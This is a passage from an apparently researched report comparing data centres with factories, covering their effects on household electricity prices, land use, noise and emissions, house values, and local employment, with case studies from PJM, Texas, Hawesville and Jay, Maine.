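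Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, they reconstruct the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They regard the design of the auction as a larger problem than data centres. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the reconstruction. PJM instead attributes its capacity shortage to a surge in data-centre demand combined with supply-chain trouble. Both explanations can be true, because a modelling error that makes supply look tighter than it is will cost more when rapid demand growth has made supply tight.

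High prices normally attract new power stations, which bring prices down again. Lahvis and colleagues say this has not happened because permits are slow, equipment for gas plants is scarce and expensive, and investors doubt both the demand forecasts and the future rules of the auction. Even at these prices, PJM bought less capacity in its last two auctions than its reliability target requires.

### Texas in 2030

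Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if Texas built all its announced data centres. The 371 projects would total 38,900 MW by 2030, of which about 8,000 MW was already running. The researchers used a computer model to find the cheapest mix of new power stations, storage and lines to serve them, and compared prices with and without the data centres from May to October, when demand in Texas is highest.

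Under 2023 weather conditions, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which adds 1.12 cents to each kWh a household uses. The new lines would cost $32.4 billion, and a typical household's share would add another 0.52 cents per kWh. The total increase is 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Under the weather conditions of other recent years, the total increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

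About two thirds of the increase therefore comes through the wholesale price, which data centres would raise even if they paid for every line they need. In the model, they cover only about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion a year that the new lines cost, because Texas divides transmission costs among customers according to their use at peak times. If data centres paid none of that cost, the total increase for households would be 1.87 cents.

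Letting developers build new gas plants beside the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents, though on-site turbines expose neighbours to noise and fumes. Even if only a quarter of the announced demand materialises, the wholesale part of the bill would rise by 0.67 cents.

The researchers describe these figures as modelled impacts under stated assumptions, not a forecast of bills. The model leaves out winter, assumes that planners know future demand perfectly, and uses an artificial network that resembles the Texas grid. The total also appears to omit what data centres would pay towards the lines Texas already has. Those payments would lower other customers' bills, so 1.64 cents is probably too high as a net effect.

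### Period, region and spare capacity

The three estimates cover different periods and very different amounts of new demand. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices began to reach bills in June 2025. The mainland United States added 21,300 MW of data-centre capacity in the ten years Watten and colleagues studied, little more than half of what the Texas model adds to one state.

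The region matters because a price rise in a shared market can spread well beyond the state that causes it. If data centres in Virginia also make capacity more expensive in Maryland and New Jersey, a comparison between those states will miss much of the increase. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighbouring states and found a small rise that was not statistically significant. But their test could easily have missed a real effect, because the highway plan scores only 0.6 on the strength test when used to measure effects on neighbouring states.

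Spare capacity probably explains most of the remaining difference. While a region has more power stations and lines than it needs, a new user mostly uses idle equipment, and its payments help cover costs that other customers would otherwise bear alone. When there is no spare capacity, the region has to build at today's prices or bid against its neighbours for existing power stations. Watten and colleagues make the same point, warning that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. JLARC's findings for Virginia also fit this explanation, since data centres were covering their costs in 2024 but their growth was likely to make power more expensive for everyone.

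For a large project in PJM's territory in late 2026, the auction results are better evidence than the national average up to 2024. In a region with plenty of spare capacity, a new data centre may still lower bills if it stays long enough to pay for what the utility builds.

### A factory with the same load

The table gives approximate average loads for a car plant, a chip plant and a smelter, using typical engineering values for the energy needed per car and per tonne of aluminium.

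| Plant | Assumption | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| Car plant | 250,000 cars a year at 0.8 MWh each | about 23 MW |
| Chip plant | One large modern plant, running day and night | 100 MW or more |
| Aluminium smelter | 500,000 tonnes a year at 14 MWh each | about 800 MW |

Amazon's 1,037 MW campus at New Carlisle can draw as much power as 45 such car plants, or somewhat more than the smelter. Replacing a car plant with a large AI campus therefore greatly increases a county's demand on the grid, but replacing a smelter with one may barely change it.

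A data centre and a factory with the same load would have mostly the same effect on other customers' bills, because wholesale prices depend on how much power a customer uses, and when and where, regardless of what the customer makes with it. The Energy Department's proposal for connecting large users likewise does not single out data centres. It covers any facility of 20 MW or more, according to the law firm White & Case.

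The pattern of use does make some difference, because a data centre usually draws electricity more steadily than a factory, although its water use often has sharper peaks. A data centre that reserves 100 MW and averages 90% of that over the year uses 788,000 MWh. A factory that reserves the same amount but runs two shifts and averages 50% uses 438,000 MWh. If the utility recovers its fixed costs through a charge on each kWh, the data centre pays 1.8 times as much towards the same equipment. In practice, many data centres run well below the capacity they reserve. Zhou and colleagues assume 90% use, but Watten and colleagues assume only 50%, at which the data centre would pay no more than the factory.

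PJM (2026) says near-constant use by data centres makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and autumn, when operators have traditionally taken power stations and lines out of service for maintenance because demand is low. A PJM official told Power Magazine that round-the-clock demand has also moved more of the risk of shortages into winter. A smelter or chip plant that runs day and night would have the same effects, while a car plant that closes at night and at weekends would have smaller ones.

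A smelter can usually switch off for an hour or two without damage because the molten metal stays hot. Some smelters sell this flexibility to grid operators. A data centre can postpone some of its computing, such as training an AI model, or start its backup generators, but its customers may not accept interruptions to services they use all the time.

Data centres differ from factories most in how much demand they are adding at once. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW in 2030, largely because of data centres. The increase is equivalent to more than thirty of the smelters in the table, and no American region is about to add that many smelters in four years. A single campus may be no worse for bills than a factory of the same size, but many similar projects are arriving with it, and together they use up the spare capacity. That is a reason for regulators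 to treat large new users differently as a class, but a weaker argument against any particular project, which would have a small effect by itself.

### Bills beyond the host town

Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) reported that the data-centre boom had raised electricity bills for nearly a fifth of Americans by October 2025, from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. Households in Washington, DC, pay more even though the big campuses are across the river in Virginia. Synapse Energy Economics (2025), a consultancy working for the city's consumer advocate, estimated that a single capacity auction added $10 a month, or 9%, to the average household bill there. That figure covers the whole rise in the capacity price, only part of which was due to data centres.

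In the Texas model, the choice of town had little effect on the wholesale price. Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5,000 MW of demand at six locations. The yearly cost of new power stations and lines ranged from $137 million near Austin to $252 million at Childress, in the north of the state. But the average wholesale price across Texas rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever the data centres went.

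Turning down a data centre will therefore probably not keep a town's electricity cheap if the project moves to another county on the same grid. Residents' bills will rise by about as much as if the town had accepted it, and the other county will collect the tax. The decision matters more for a town with its own small utility, because a new substation for one huge customer could be a large part of that utility's costs.

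### Large-load tariffs

The most common remedy is a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very large users. It typically requires them to sign a long contract and pay a minimum amount whether or not they use the power. Watten and colleagues mention Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have sought such commitments.

In the example at the start of this section, the data centre would normally pay about $93 million a year towards fixed costs if its equipment costs $60 million. A minimum bill of 60% of that would bring in $56 million even if the data centre never opened, and other customers would pay 5.04 cents per kWh instead of 5.6. If the equipment costs $200 million, the same rule brings in only $70 million and other customers pay 6.3 cents. A minimum set as a share of the normal bill therefore protects other customers well only if the new equipment is cheap. If it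 is expensive, the utility needs to tie the payment to what it has spent.

Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approved a new rate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers in November 2025. From January 2027, new customers with a demand of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts. They will pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less. This gives developers a reason to reserve only what they expect to need, which should make forecasts more reliable. But a power station can last much longer than 14 years, so other customers still bear some of the risk of paying for it.

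A tariff of this kind addresses the cost of local equipment and the risk that expected demand fails to appear. It does much less to limit wholesale energy and capacity prices, which apply across the whole region. In the Texas model, a tariff that made data centres pay for all their new lines would remove only about a third of the increase in household costs. It is also unclear whether data centres will have to pay for all their lines. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets and interstate lines, did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

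### The pledge and PJM's plans

In March 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their demand for energy and infrastructure. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, even if they want to. Data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction at the same price, so a company's demand can raise other customers' bills even when it pays its own in full.

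Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own generation. Those that cannot would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. This would stop their demand from affecting household prices, as long as the generation is new. If a data centre signed a contract with an existing power station, that station would no longer be available to other customers, whose prices could still rise.

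PJM has proposed a less drastic approach, in two parts. The first was a curtailment plan, described in Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), which would have let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. Other customers would then have had less need to pay for extra reserves. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might discriminate unfairly between customers.

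The second part is a one-off purchase of new capacity to fill a shortfall of about 6,800 MW, with contracts of up to 15 years. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC accepted much of this in September but suspended it for five months and raised concerns about who would pay. In the amended version that PJM (2026) filed on 29 October, bidding would start in March 2027, and each area would pay according to its growth in large loads. The charge would go to the companies that supply electricity in each area, which serve households as well as data centres, so the cost would not necessarily fall on the customers responsible for the growth. PJM has acknowledged that the plan depends on states to protect retail customers from cost shifts, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

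The size of the purchase is now very uncertain. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have cut their forecasts of large loads, and that analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW. If PJM had bought the full 6,800 MW at its ceiling of $555 per megawatt per day but needed only 630 MW, the surplus would have cost about $1.25 billion a year for up to 15 years.

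The ordinary capacity auction has the same weakness because it also depends on forecasts. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They say going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### Ireland's connection rules

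Ireland's requirements go further than any of these American schemes. Data centres used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the national energy regulator replaced this restriction with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and takes part in the wholesale market. After a grace period, it must also cover 80% of its annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

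Ireland's rule deals with reserve capacity directly, because a data centre that brings its own plant does not have to compete with households for the existing supply. It should also reduce the damage if a project fails, since the developer has paid for the plant. However, the cheapest way to comply will often be to build a gas-fired power station next to the data centre, which puts part of the burden back on the neighbours. PJM's rejected plan included a milder version, under which data centres could bring their own new capacity. Ireland could impose its rule more easily because one national regulator oversees both the connections and the market, whereas in the United States those powers are divided between FERC and the states.

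## Land: area taken, alternative uses and effects on neighbours

Large data centre campuses now cover about as much ground as big car plants. A data centre with its own power station needs more land, and its neighbours have to live beside the power station too. How much a host community loses depends mainly on who else would have used the site and how close the nearest houses are.

### Acreage

The table gives the area of each whole site, including substations, on-site power plants, buffer strips and land held for expansion. The figures for Abilene, Shackelford and Doña Ana come from a fact sheet by Oracle (2025), which is developing those campuses with OpenAI. The factory figures are the companies' published figures, rounded.

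| Site | Use | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Data centre | 3,200–3,650 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Data centre with gas plant | 1,400 |
| Abilene, Texas | Data centre with gas plant | 1,100 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Data centre with gas plant | 700 |
| Hyundai, near Savannah, Georgia | Car plant | 2,900 |
| Toyota, Georgetown, Kentucky | Car plant | 1,300 |
| BMW, Spartanburg, South Carolina | Car plant | 1,150 |
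| Intel, near Columbus, Ohio | Chip plant | 1,000 |

Hyperion's area is given as a range because reports differ. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports more than 3,200 acres, while the parcels described in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026) add up to about 3,650 acres.

Buildings take up little of this land. Abilene's eight buildings will have up to 4 million square feet (92 acres) of floor space, equal to 8% of the site, and the share at Shackelford is 12%. The rest is for power equipment, roads, drainage and the open ground between the halls and the fence.

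The table excludes land outside the site. For Hyperion, Meta has agreed to finance seven gas plants, batteries at three sites and about 240 miles of high-voltage line, according to Quartz (2026). A car plant needs no comparable power infrastructure. A 200-foot-wide corridor for the line would cover about 5,800 acres, more than the campus, although farmers can usually keep working the land under the wires.

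Meta promised 500 permanent jobs on the original 2,250 acres of its Hyperion data centre, or 4.5 acres per job. BMW employs about 11,000 people at its Spartanburg car plant, or roughly a tenth of an acre per job. Critics are right that data centres use far more land per job, even though their sites are no bigger than those of large factories.

### Farmland and metropolitan areas

Researchers at New York University found that 97.5% of American data centres are in metropolitan areas (NYU Tandon, *Report Finds Most Data Centers in Urban, Not Rural, Areas*). This seems to contradict *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on more than 1,500 planned sites, most of them rural.

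The two figures differ partly because one describes existing centres and the other new ones. Definitions probably matter too, because official metropolitan areas consist of whole counties and so include a lot of open country. Newton County belongs to metropolitan Atlanta, and Doña Ana County, which is mostly desert, is a metropolitan area by itself. Counting data centres also gives a small city building the same weight as a 3,000-acre campus, so the rural share of the land could be much higher than the rural share of the buildings.

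farmdoc daily (2026), an agricultural economics service at the University of Illinois, says modern AI data centres need 500 to 800 acres and that many rural ones stand on farmland. If all 1,500 planned sites took 800 acres of farmland each, they would use 1.2 million acres, or about 0.14% of the country's 880 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because many planned centres are smaller and some will never open.

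The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that three major projects in Texas are expected to use at least 16,000 acres in total. The state converted more than 1.8 million acres to non-agricultural use between 2017 and 2022, or about 16,000 acres every sixteen days. Data centres are a small part of the national loss of farmland, but a single campus can take a large share of the good soil in one district.

Masley goes further in *Data center land use issues are fake*, arguing that America has plenty of land, that it should have much less farmland, and that data centres bring in more revenue per unit of area than any other building. The last point depends on whether area means floor space or the whole site. At Abilene, revenue per acre of site would be only about a twelfth of revenue per acre of floor. The hypothetical campus described earlier still pays twice as much local tax per acre of site as the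 factory, so the argument holds, but by a far smaller margin than if only the buildings' area were counted.

Market prices also leave out some of what people value in land. A developer offered Mervin Raudabaugh, an 85-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, $15 million for 261 acres. According to AgWeb's *Land Rush*, he took $2 million from a farmland trust instead, so the land would stay a farm.

### What the site could have done instead

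A data centre's opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the resources it uses, including land. This cost matters to a town only if someone would otherwise put those resources to that use reasonably soon.

Suppose a data centre would bring a town $5 million a year for 20 years, or $100 million in all, and a factory on the same land would bring $8 million a year. If the town refuses the data centre and a factory arrives after five years, the town collects $120 million over the 20 years, which is $20 million more than the data centre would have brought. If the factory takes ten years to arrive, the town collects $80 million, which is $20 million less. The break-even delay is seven and a half years, or shorter if the town counts interest. If there is only an even chance that a factory ever comes, refusing brings in $80 million on average at most, even if the factory would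 come at once. A county with several good sites can accept both, so it gives up very little by using one for a data centre.

The opportunity cost of a data centre's water and electricity depends on how much it reserves, which can be much more than it uses. The Microsoft site in Wisconsin requested capacity for 700,000 gallons of water a day and will seldom use it all. That would be enough for a factory that needs 450,000 gallons on its highest day, but the utility can't promise the factory capacity it has already reserved for the data centre.

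Grid capacity probably has the highest opportunity cost of the resources involved. If a substation has 300 MW to spare, the hypothetical campus would use all of it and employ 200 people, while ten of the hypothetical factories could share it and employ 10,000. However, few counties have ten factories waiting, and the shortage lasts only until the utility can add capacity, though that may take many years.

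### Smelters that became data centres

Aluminium smelters are the clearest place to look for factories displaced by data centres, because both need a very large supply of cheap power. Century Aluminum idled its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022, when electricity prices soared, and sold it in early 2026 for $200 million to TeraWulf, a company that began in bitcoin mining. TeraWulf is turning the site into a data centre, which Anthropic has leased for 20 years for a total of $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026), a Russian trade report. The campus should eventually supply 401 MW to its computers.

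Massena, in northern New York, has a similar history. Alcoa closed its Massena East smelter in 2014 after losing to cheaper producers abroad. Bitcoin miners moved into part of it in 2018, and their successor wants to convert the whole site to a data centre drawing up to 635 MW. In October 2026 Alcoa agreed to sell part of the land to an unnamed data-centre company for up to $315 million. These details come from 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

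In both towns the smelter had stopped before the data centre arrived, so no working factory lost its power. The towns did lose the chance that a smelter might restart, but that chance was already small, and competition from data centres makes it smaller. A research centre at SAFE, an American energy policy group, estimates that a new smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete internationally, while a data centre can operate at about $115. For a smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year at 14 MWh a tonne, the difference would be $525 million a year, or $1,050 a tonne. No smelter could match that price, although Emirates Global Aluminium still plans to build one in Oklahoma, which would be the first new American smelter since 1980.

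General Motors stopped making cars at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, in 2019, and the site later passed to Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer. Epoch AI expects a data centre there to draw on the substation that already serves the plant. The town has since banned further data centres.

Displacement could also happen earlier. A manufacturer who hears that a county has no spare power until the 2030s will look elsewhere, and nobody records the factory that the county might have had. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't prove that this is rare.

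### The paper mill at Jay, Maine

Jay, Maine, looks like the opposite case, a site that no manufacturer wants. International Paper opened the Androscoggin mill there in 1965, and it once employed more than a thousand people. An explosion badly damaged the mill in 2020 and it closed in 2023, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). The new owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, shipped the paper machines to Pakistan and planned a $550 million data centre in the empty buildings. The Office of the Governor of Maine (2026) expected the project to create at least 100 permanent jobs, and the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres because the bill made no exception for Jay.

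The project would have used far less water than the mill. Tony McDonald, one of the owners, told Bruns in *SHUTDOWN 2.0* that the mill took 35 to 45 million gallons a day and that the data centre would need about 300,000. These figures somewhat overstate the difference in consumption, because a paper mill returns most of its water to the river. But even if the mill evaporated only a tenth of what it took, it consumed more than ten times as much as the data centre would. McDonald described the cooling as closed-loop, but some part of it must be open, because the 300,000 gallons would replace evaporated water. That daily amount is about two and a half times what the median facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdraws, though at Jay it would come from the river, not the town's drinking water.

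The local utility can deliver 82 MW to the site today and, according to McDonald, could deliver 200 MW or more without changes to the grid. He also planned a 150 MW solar array.

If the mill would otherwise stay empty, using it for a data centre has almost no opportunity cost, and even a modest number of jobs is a gain. But manufacturers have shown some interest in Jay. JGT2 turned to data centres only after Godfrey Forest Products dropped a plan to make wood panels there. McDonald told The Maine Monitor that federal tariffs had undermined Godfrey's financing (*Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan*). He has since mentioned other large manufacturing prospects. He also helped to redevelop a closed mill in Madison, which became a wood-fibre insulation factory (Mainebiz, *Planning advances for redevelopment of former paper mill in Jay*).

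A factory at Jay is therefore possible, though none has committed to the site in the three years since the mill closed. The data centre would fill about 1 million square feet, nearly all the building space that remains after demolition, so a later factory would need new buildings on the rest of the 1,000-acre site.

The data centre may not open either. Its operator, Sentinel Data Centers, had withdrawn by June 2026. McDonald blames public opposition, which he says made potential customers fear delays. In November JGT2 revived the plan and applied for state permits, but the governor-elect said Jay should not be a "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 will hold an open house for residents on 10 December.

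### Noise and diesel fumes

Most of the noise from a data centre comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from generators during tests and outages. A factory can be louder, with presses, loading bays and reversing lorries, but many factories go quiet at night. Over open ground, sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a hum of 65 decibels at 200 feet drops to about 53 at 800 feet. Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly close to the building. Low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, and the usual decibel scale gives it little weight, so a town that sets only an ordinary decibel limit may still get complaints.

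Backup diesel generators emit a lot of pollution per hour but run for few hours a year. American emission standards allow a common type of large emergency generator about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides (which help form smog) and unburned fuel per kWh. A 100 MW data centre running all its generators at full power for 20 hours a year would emit up to about 14 tons of these pollutants. City Journal says that Hyundai's planned steel mill in Louisiana, which its backers call green, will emit hundreds of tons a year of nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide. On this measure an ordinary data centre is clearly cleaner than heavy industry. The advantage shrinks if grid operators ask data centres to run their generators whenever power is short, since 200 hours a year would produce up to about 140 tons.

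### Gas turbines near Memphis

The comparison is very different when a data centre generates its own power all year. The best-known case is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX. The data centre's gas turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed turbines there without air permits. The plaintiffs say there are at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of 495 MW, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

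That is probably several times the steel mill's figure, which City Journal gives only as "hundreds of tons." If the turbines ran at full power all year, it would come to about 0.8 pounds per MWh. A modern gas plant with catalytic controls emits perhaps a tenth as much per MWh, so most of the pollution is avoidable. The NAACP wants the court to order controls.

Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The court rejected the government's attempt to end the case on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines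 are not exempt as "mobile sources". The case continues, and the court has not yet ordered any controls or penalties.

Southaven residents have sued separately over noise. They say the plant has reduced the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several claims, which they say rest on flawed legal theories.

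On-site gas power is becoming common. Oracle says gas engines will power the Shackelford campus and gas turbines the one in Doña Ana County. It says the turbines will avoid any effect on local electricity bills. That may well be true, but it shifts the burden from bill payers across the region to people living downwind, who are exposed to the emissions. A campus that draws on the grid also causes emissions, which mostly affect people near the power stations.

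### Traffic and damage to wells

Once open, a data centre creates much less traffic than a factory. The hypothetical campus with 200 employees generates about 400 commuting trips a day, compared with 2,000 for the factory with 1,000. Unlike a data centre, which sends its output over cables, a car plant also has to ship its product. A plant that makes 250,000 cars a year and sends them all out by road, nine to a lorry, would fill about 110 lorries every working day, not counting deliveries of parts.

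Building a large data centre can put as many vehicles on rural roads as a very large factory does, for several years. Oracle counts more than 6,400 construction workers a day at Abilene, and KPEL reports that Hyperion will need about 7,500 in Richland Parish, which has only about 20,000 residents. The workers also need somewhere to live. Alexander Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) that projects large relative to their host community have driven up rents and displaced residents.

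Building work may also damage nearby wells. Some families in Newton County suspect it damaged theirs, though the cause is disputed. A factory of the same size carries the same risk because it needs the same digging and grading. A host community can prevent most such disputes by having the developer test nearby wells before and after the work.

### House prices near a site

House prices reflect these nuisances, because buyers pay less for a home if noise, fumes or an ugly view bother them. Hubbard reported that studies find no broad effect of data centres on home prices and that the documented risk is confined to properties right next to a site. He cited George Mason University research on Northern Virginia, where the housing market is unusually strong, so the result may not hold in a small rural town. Price effects across whole counties also include the influence of jobs and taxes, so they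 need to be considered separately.

Factories that emit toxic pollution seem to do more damage to nearby home values. *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values* (Currie, Davis, Greenstone and Walker, 2015) examined 1,600 openings and closings of such plants and found that an opening reduced the value of homes within half a mile by about 11%. A clean assembly plant would presumably do less harm, and a data centre with uncontrolled gas turbines might do more than the Virginian research suggests.

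Prices can't capture everything residents object to. Participants at the rural symposium that Brookings summarised thought opposition was often less about water or bills than about losing a way of life and control over the community's future. Some people who feel this way would never sell, so their loss does not appear in any sale price. A large factory on the same fields could provoke similar feelings, though it would offer more residents a job.

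An average can also hide a serious loss for a few households. Suppose 1,000 homes worth $500,000 each lie within a mile of a campus, and the 20 that border it lose 10% of their value. The average falls by only 0.2%, too small for any study to detect, but each of the 20 owners has lost $50,000. Their losses total $1 million, so a developer spending billions could easily guarantee those owners the value their homes had before the project.

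## Jobs at the site

Most people who work in a running data centre monitor, maintain or guard equipment that runs by itself. JLARC's typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 workers. About half are direct employees: facility managers, engineers, maintenance staff and the data technicians who look after the servers. The rest are electricians, pipefitters and security guards who work there full time for contractors. Average pay across both groups is about $100,000 a year, but most of the workers counted in that average are in Northern Virginia, where wages are high, so pay in a rural host community would probably be lower.

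### Why a bigger data centre needs few extra staff

In August 2026 TeraWulf (2026) gave Kentucky's government a full list of the jobs planned at the 482 MW data centre it is building on the Hawesville smelter site. The 95 jobs include 56 operators, 15 maintenance technicians, 7 IT technicians and 4 guards. Anthropic, the tenant, will add its own staff, and TeraWulf expects up to 95 more.

Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for holidays and sickness, so the 56 operators can fill about eleven posts. The number of posts depends mostly on how many buildings, control rooms and gates the site has. If a company fills the same hall with racks that use eight times as much power, it needs more cooling equipment but far fewer than eight times as many people. Much of the skilled work also happens elsewhere. According to *Not All Data Centers Are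 Created Equal* (2026), an analysis by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, almost 60% of hyperscale companies' employees are engineers, who can work remotely or at headquarters.

This is true of a single site but less so of a whole state. Virginia's data centres had over 8,000 workers in 2023 and used about 5,050 MW, or 1.6 jobs per MW. Operators added 1,610 jobs in the year to June 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The main utility connected 977 MW of data centres in 2024, according to Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026), so the ratio has hardly changed. This is probably because the state's industry has grown by adding buildings, each with its own crew.

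The newest campuses employ far fewer people per megawatt. Latitude Media, an energy news site, gives a benchmark of 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW for the most automated ones. At that rate, a 300 MW data centre would employ 75 to 120 people, compared with about 475 at Virginia's average. Hawesville's plan implies 20 to 39 workers per 100 MW, depending on the tenant, so the benchmark looks about right for a new AI campus.

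Latitude Media misapplies its own benchmark to the paper mill at Jay, Maine. It assumes a load of 250 MW and predicts 25 to 40 operators, far below the 100 jobs that the governor cited. At that load, the benchmark gives 63 to 100. At the 82 MW that the local utility can deliver today, the benchmark gives 21 to 33, so the governor's figure is plausible only if the site gets much more power.

Sources disagree about whether colocation or hyperscale centres employ more people. Revelio Labs finds that colocation companies employ over ten times as many per square foot, partly because they need sales and support staff for their tenants. Conduit Street, the blog of Maryland's association of counties, summarises a *Governing* article that puts colocation at only 20 to 30 permanent staff per 100 MW and suggests that hyperscale campuses may have more. The two sources are probably describing different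 kinds of building. A small data centre in a city might have a hundred tenants and need staff to serve them. The huge Hawesville site has one tenant, and its landlord's 95 jobs come to 20 per 100 MW. I would put less weight on Revelio Labs' figures, which imply 1,000 or more on-site jobs for each new data centre.

### Construction and replacement

Construction jobs also pay well. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, puts their average pay in Georgia at about $78,000 a year. In Virginia, a fully trained electrician can earn $116,000 before overtime.

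Construction jobs are temporary, but they make up a large share of the work a data centre creates. Suppose the crew for one building peaks at 1,500 and averages 750 over 18 months. That is 1,125 person-years of work, which the 50 permanent staff would take more than 22 years to match. Opponents who count only the permanent jobs therefore leave out about half of the employment in the building's first two decades. How much the host community benefits, though, depends largely on who gets the construction jobs.

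Good figures for the share of builders who travel in from elsewhere are hard to find. The share must be high in a small place, since the builders at Hyperion would equal more than a third of the parish's population, including children. A county with a single campus cannot offer builders a series of local projects, but northern Virginia has so many that they can move from one to the next without leaving home. An electricians' union there has expanded its apprentice classes from 300 to 500.

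Some of the construction-phase work recurs when the operator replaces its computers, usually after five years, though the Virginia Department of Taxation notes that more companies are now waiting longer. Replacement takes much less work than the original job because nobody has to clear land, pour concrete or put up steel again. JLARC's consultants attributed 35,000 direct jobs in Virginia to the construction phase, of which about 7,000 were in making and installing computer equipment. Those 7,000 are a rough upper limit on the jobs that could recur, and some of them are in factories far from the site.

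Employment normally falls steeply after construction in heavy industry too. A smelter that Century Aluminum proposed in 2024 would have needed 5,500 construction workers and then 1,000 permanent workers, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development (2024). The drop is steeper at Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, from more than 4,000 workers to a little over 300 (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*).

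### A smelter, a car plant and a chip plant

Hawesville allows an unusually direct comparison because the data centre takes over the smelter's land and grid connection. The smelter had about 628 workers when it closed, according to the Associated Press' *Kentucky aluminum plant cuts off production, lays off 600 workers* (2022). The data centre will have 95 to 190, so the smelter employed between three and seven times as many people. The smelter was running at 80% of its capacity of 250,000 tonnes a year, S&P Global (2022) reported. At 14 MWh a tonne, that output required an average of about 320 MW, or two jobs per MW. Using the full 482 MW connection instead gives 1.3 jobs per MW.

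The best-documented car plant is Hyundai's near Savannah, Georgia. According to AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, more than 4,000 people work on the campus, including those at six suppliers, and the assembly plant alone should employ more than 2,000 by the end of 2026. Hyundai has not published the plant's electrical load, but longform.social's *Hyundai Motor Group opens major electric vehicle plant in Georgia* reports that 5.2 MW of solar panels cover about 5% of its energy use. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their capacity on average, which implies a load of very roughly 20 MW, close to the 23 MW estimated earlier for a typical car plant.

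The chip-plant figures use the 3,000 jobs and $20 billion that Intel originally announced for Ohio in 2022. The table assumes at least 100 MW for each of Intel's two plants. The figure per dollar for Virginia's data centres comes from Food & Water Watch, which counted one permanent job for every $13 million in announcements since 1990. Hyundai's figure per dollar uses the 3,129 workers and $5.3 billion that the company had reported by June 2025 (AJC, 2025), and its figure per MW covers only the assembly plant. Dashes mark missing figures.

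| Site | Permanent jobs | Per MW | Per $1 billion | Per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville data centre (planned) | 95–190 | 0.2–0.4 | 7–14 | – |
| Virginia's data centres | 8,000 | 1.6 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Hawesville smelter | 628 | 1.3–2.0 | – | – |
| Hyundai, Georgia | 4,000 | about 100 | 590 | 1.4 |
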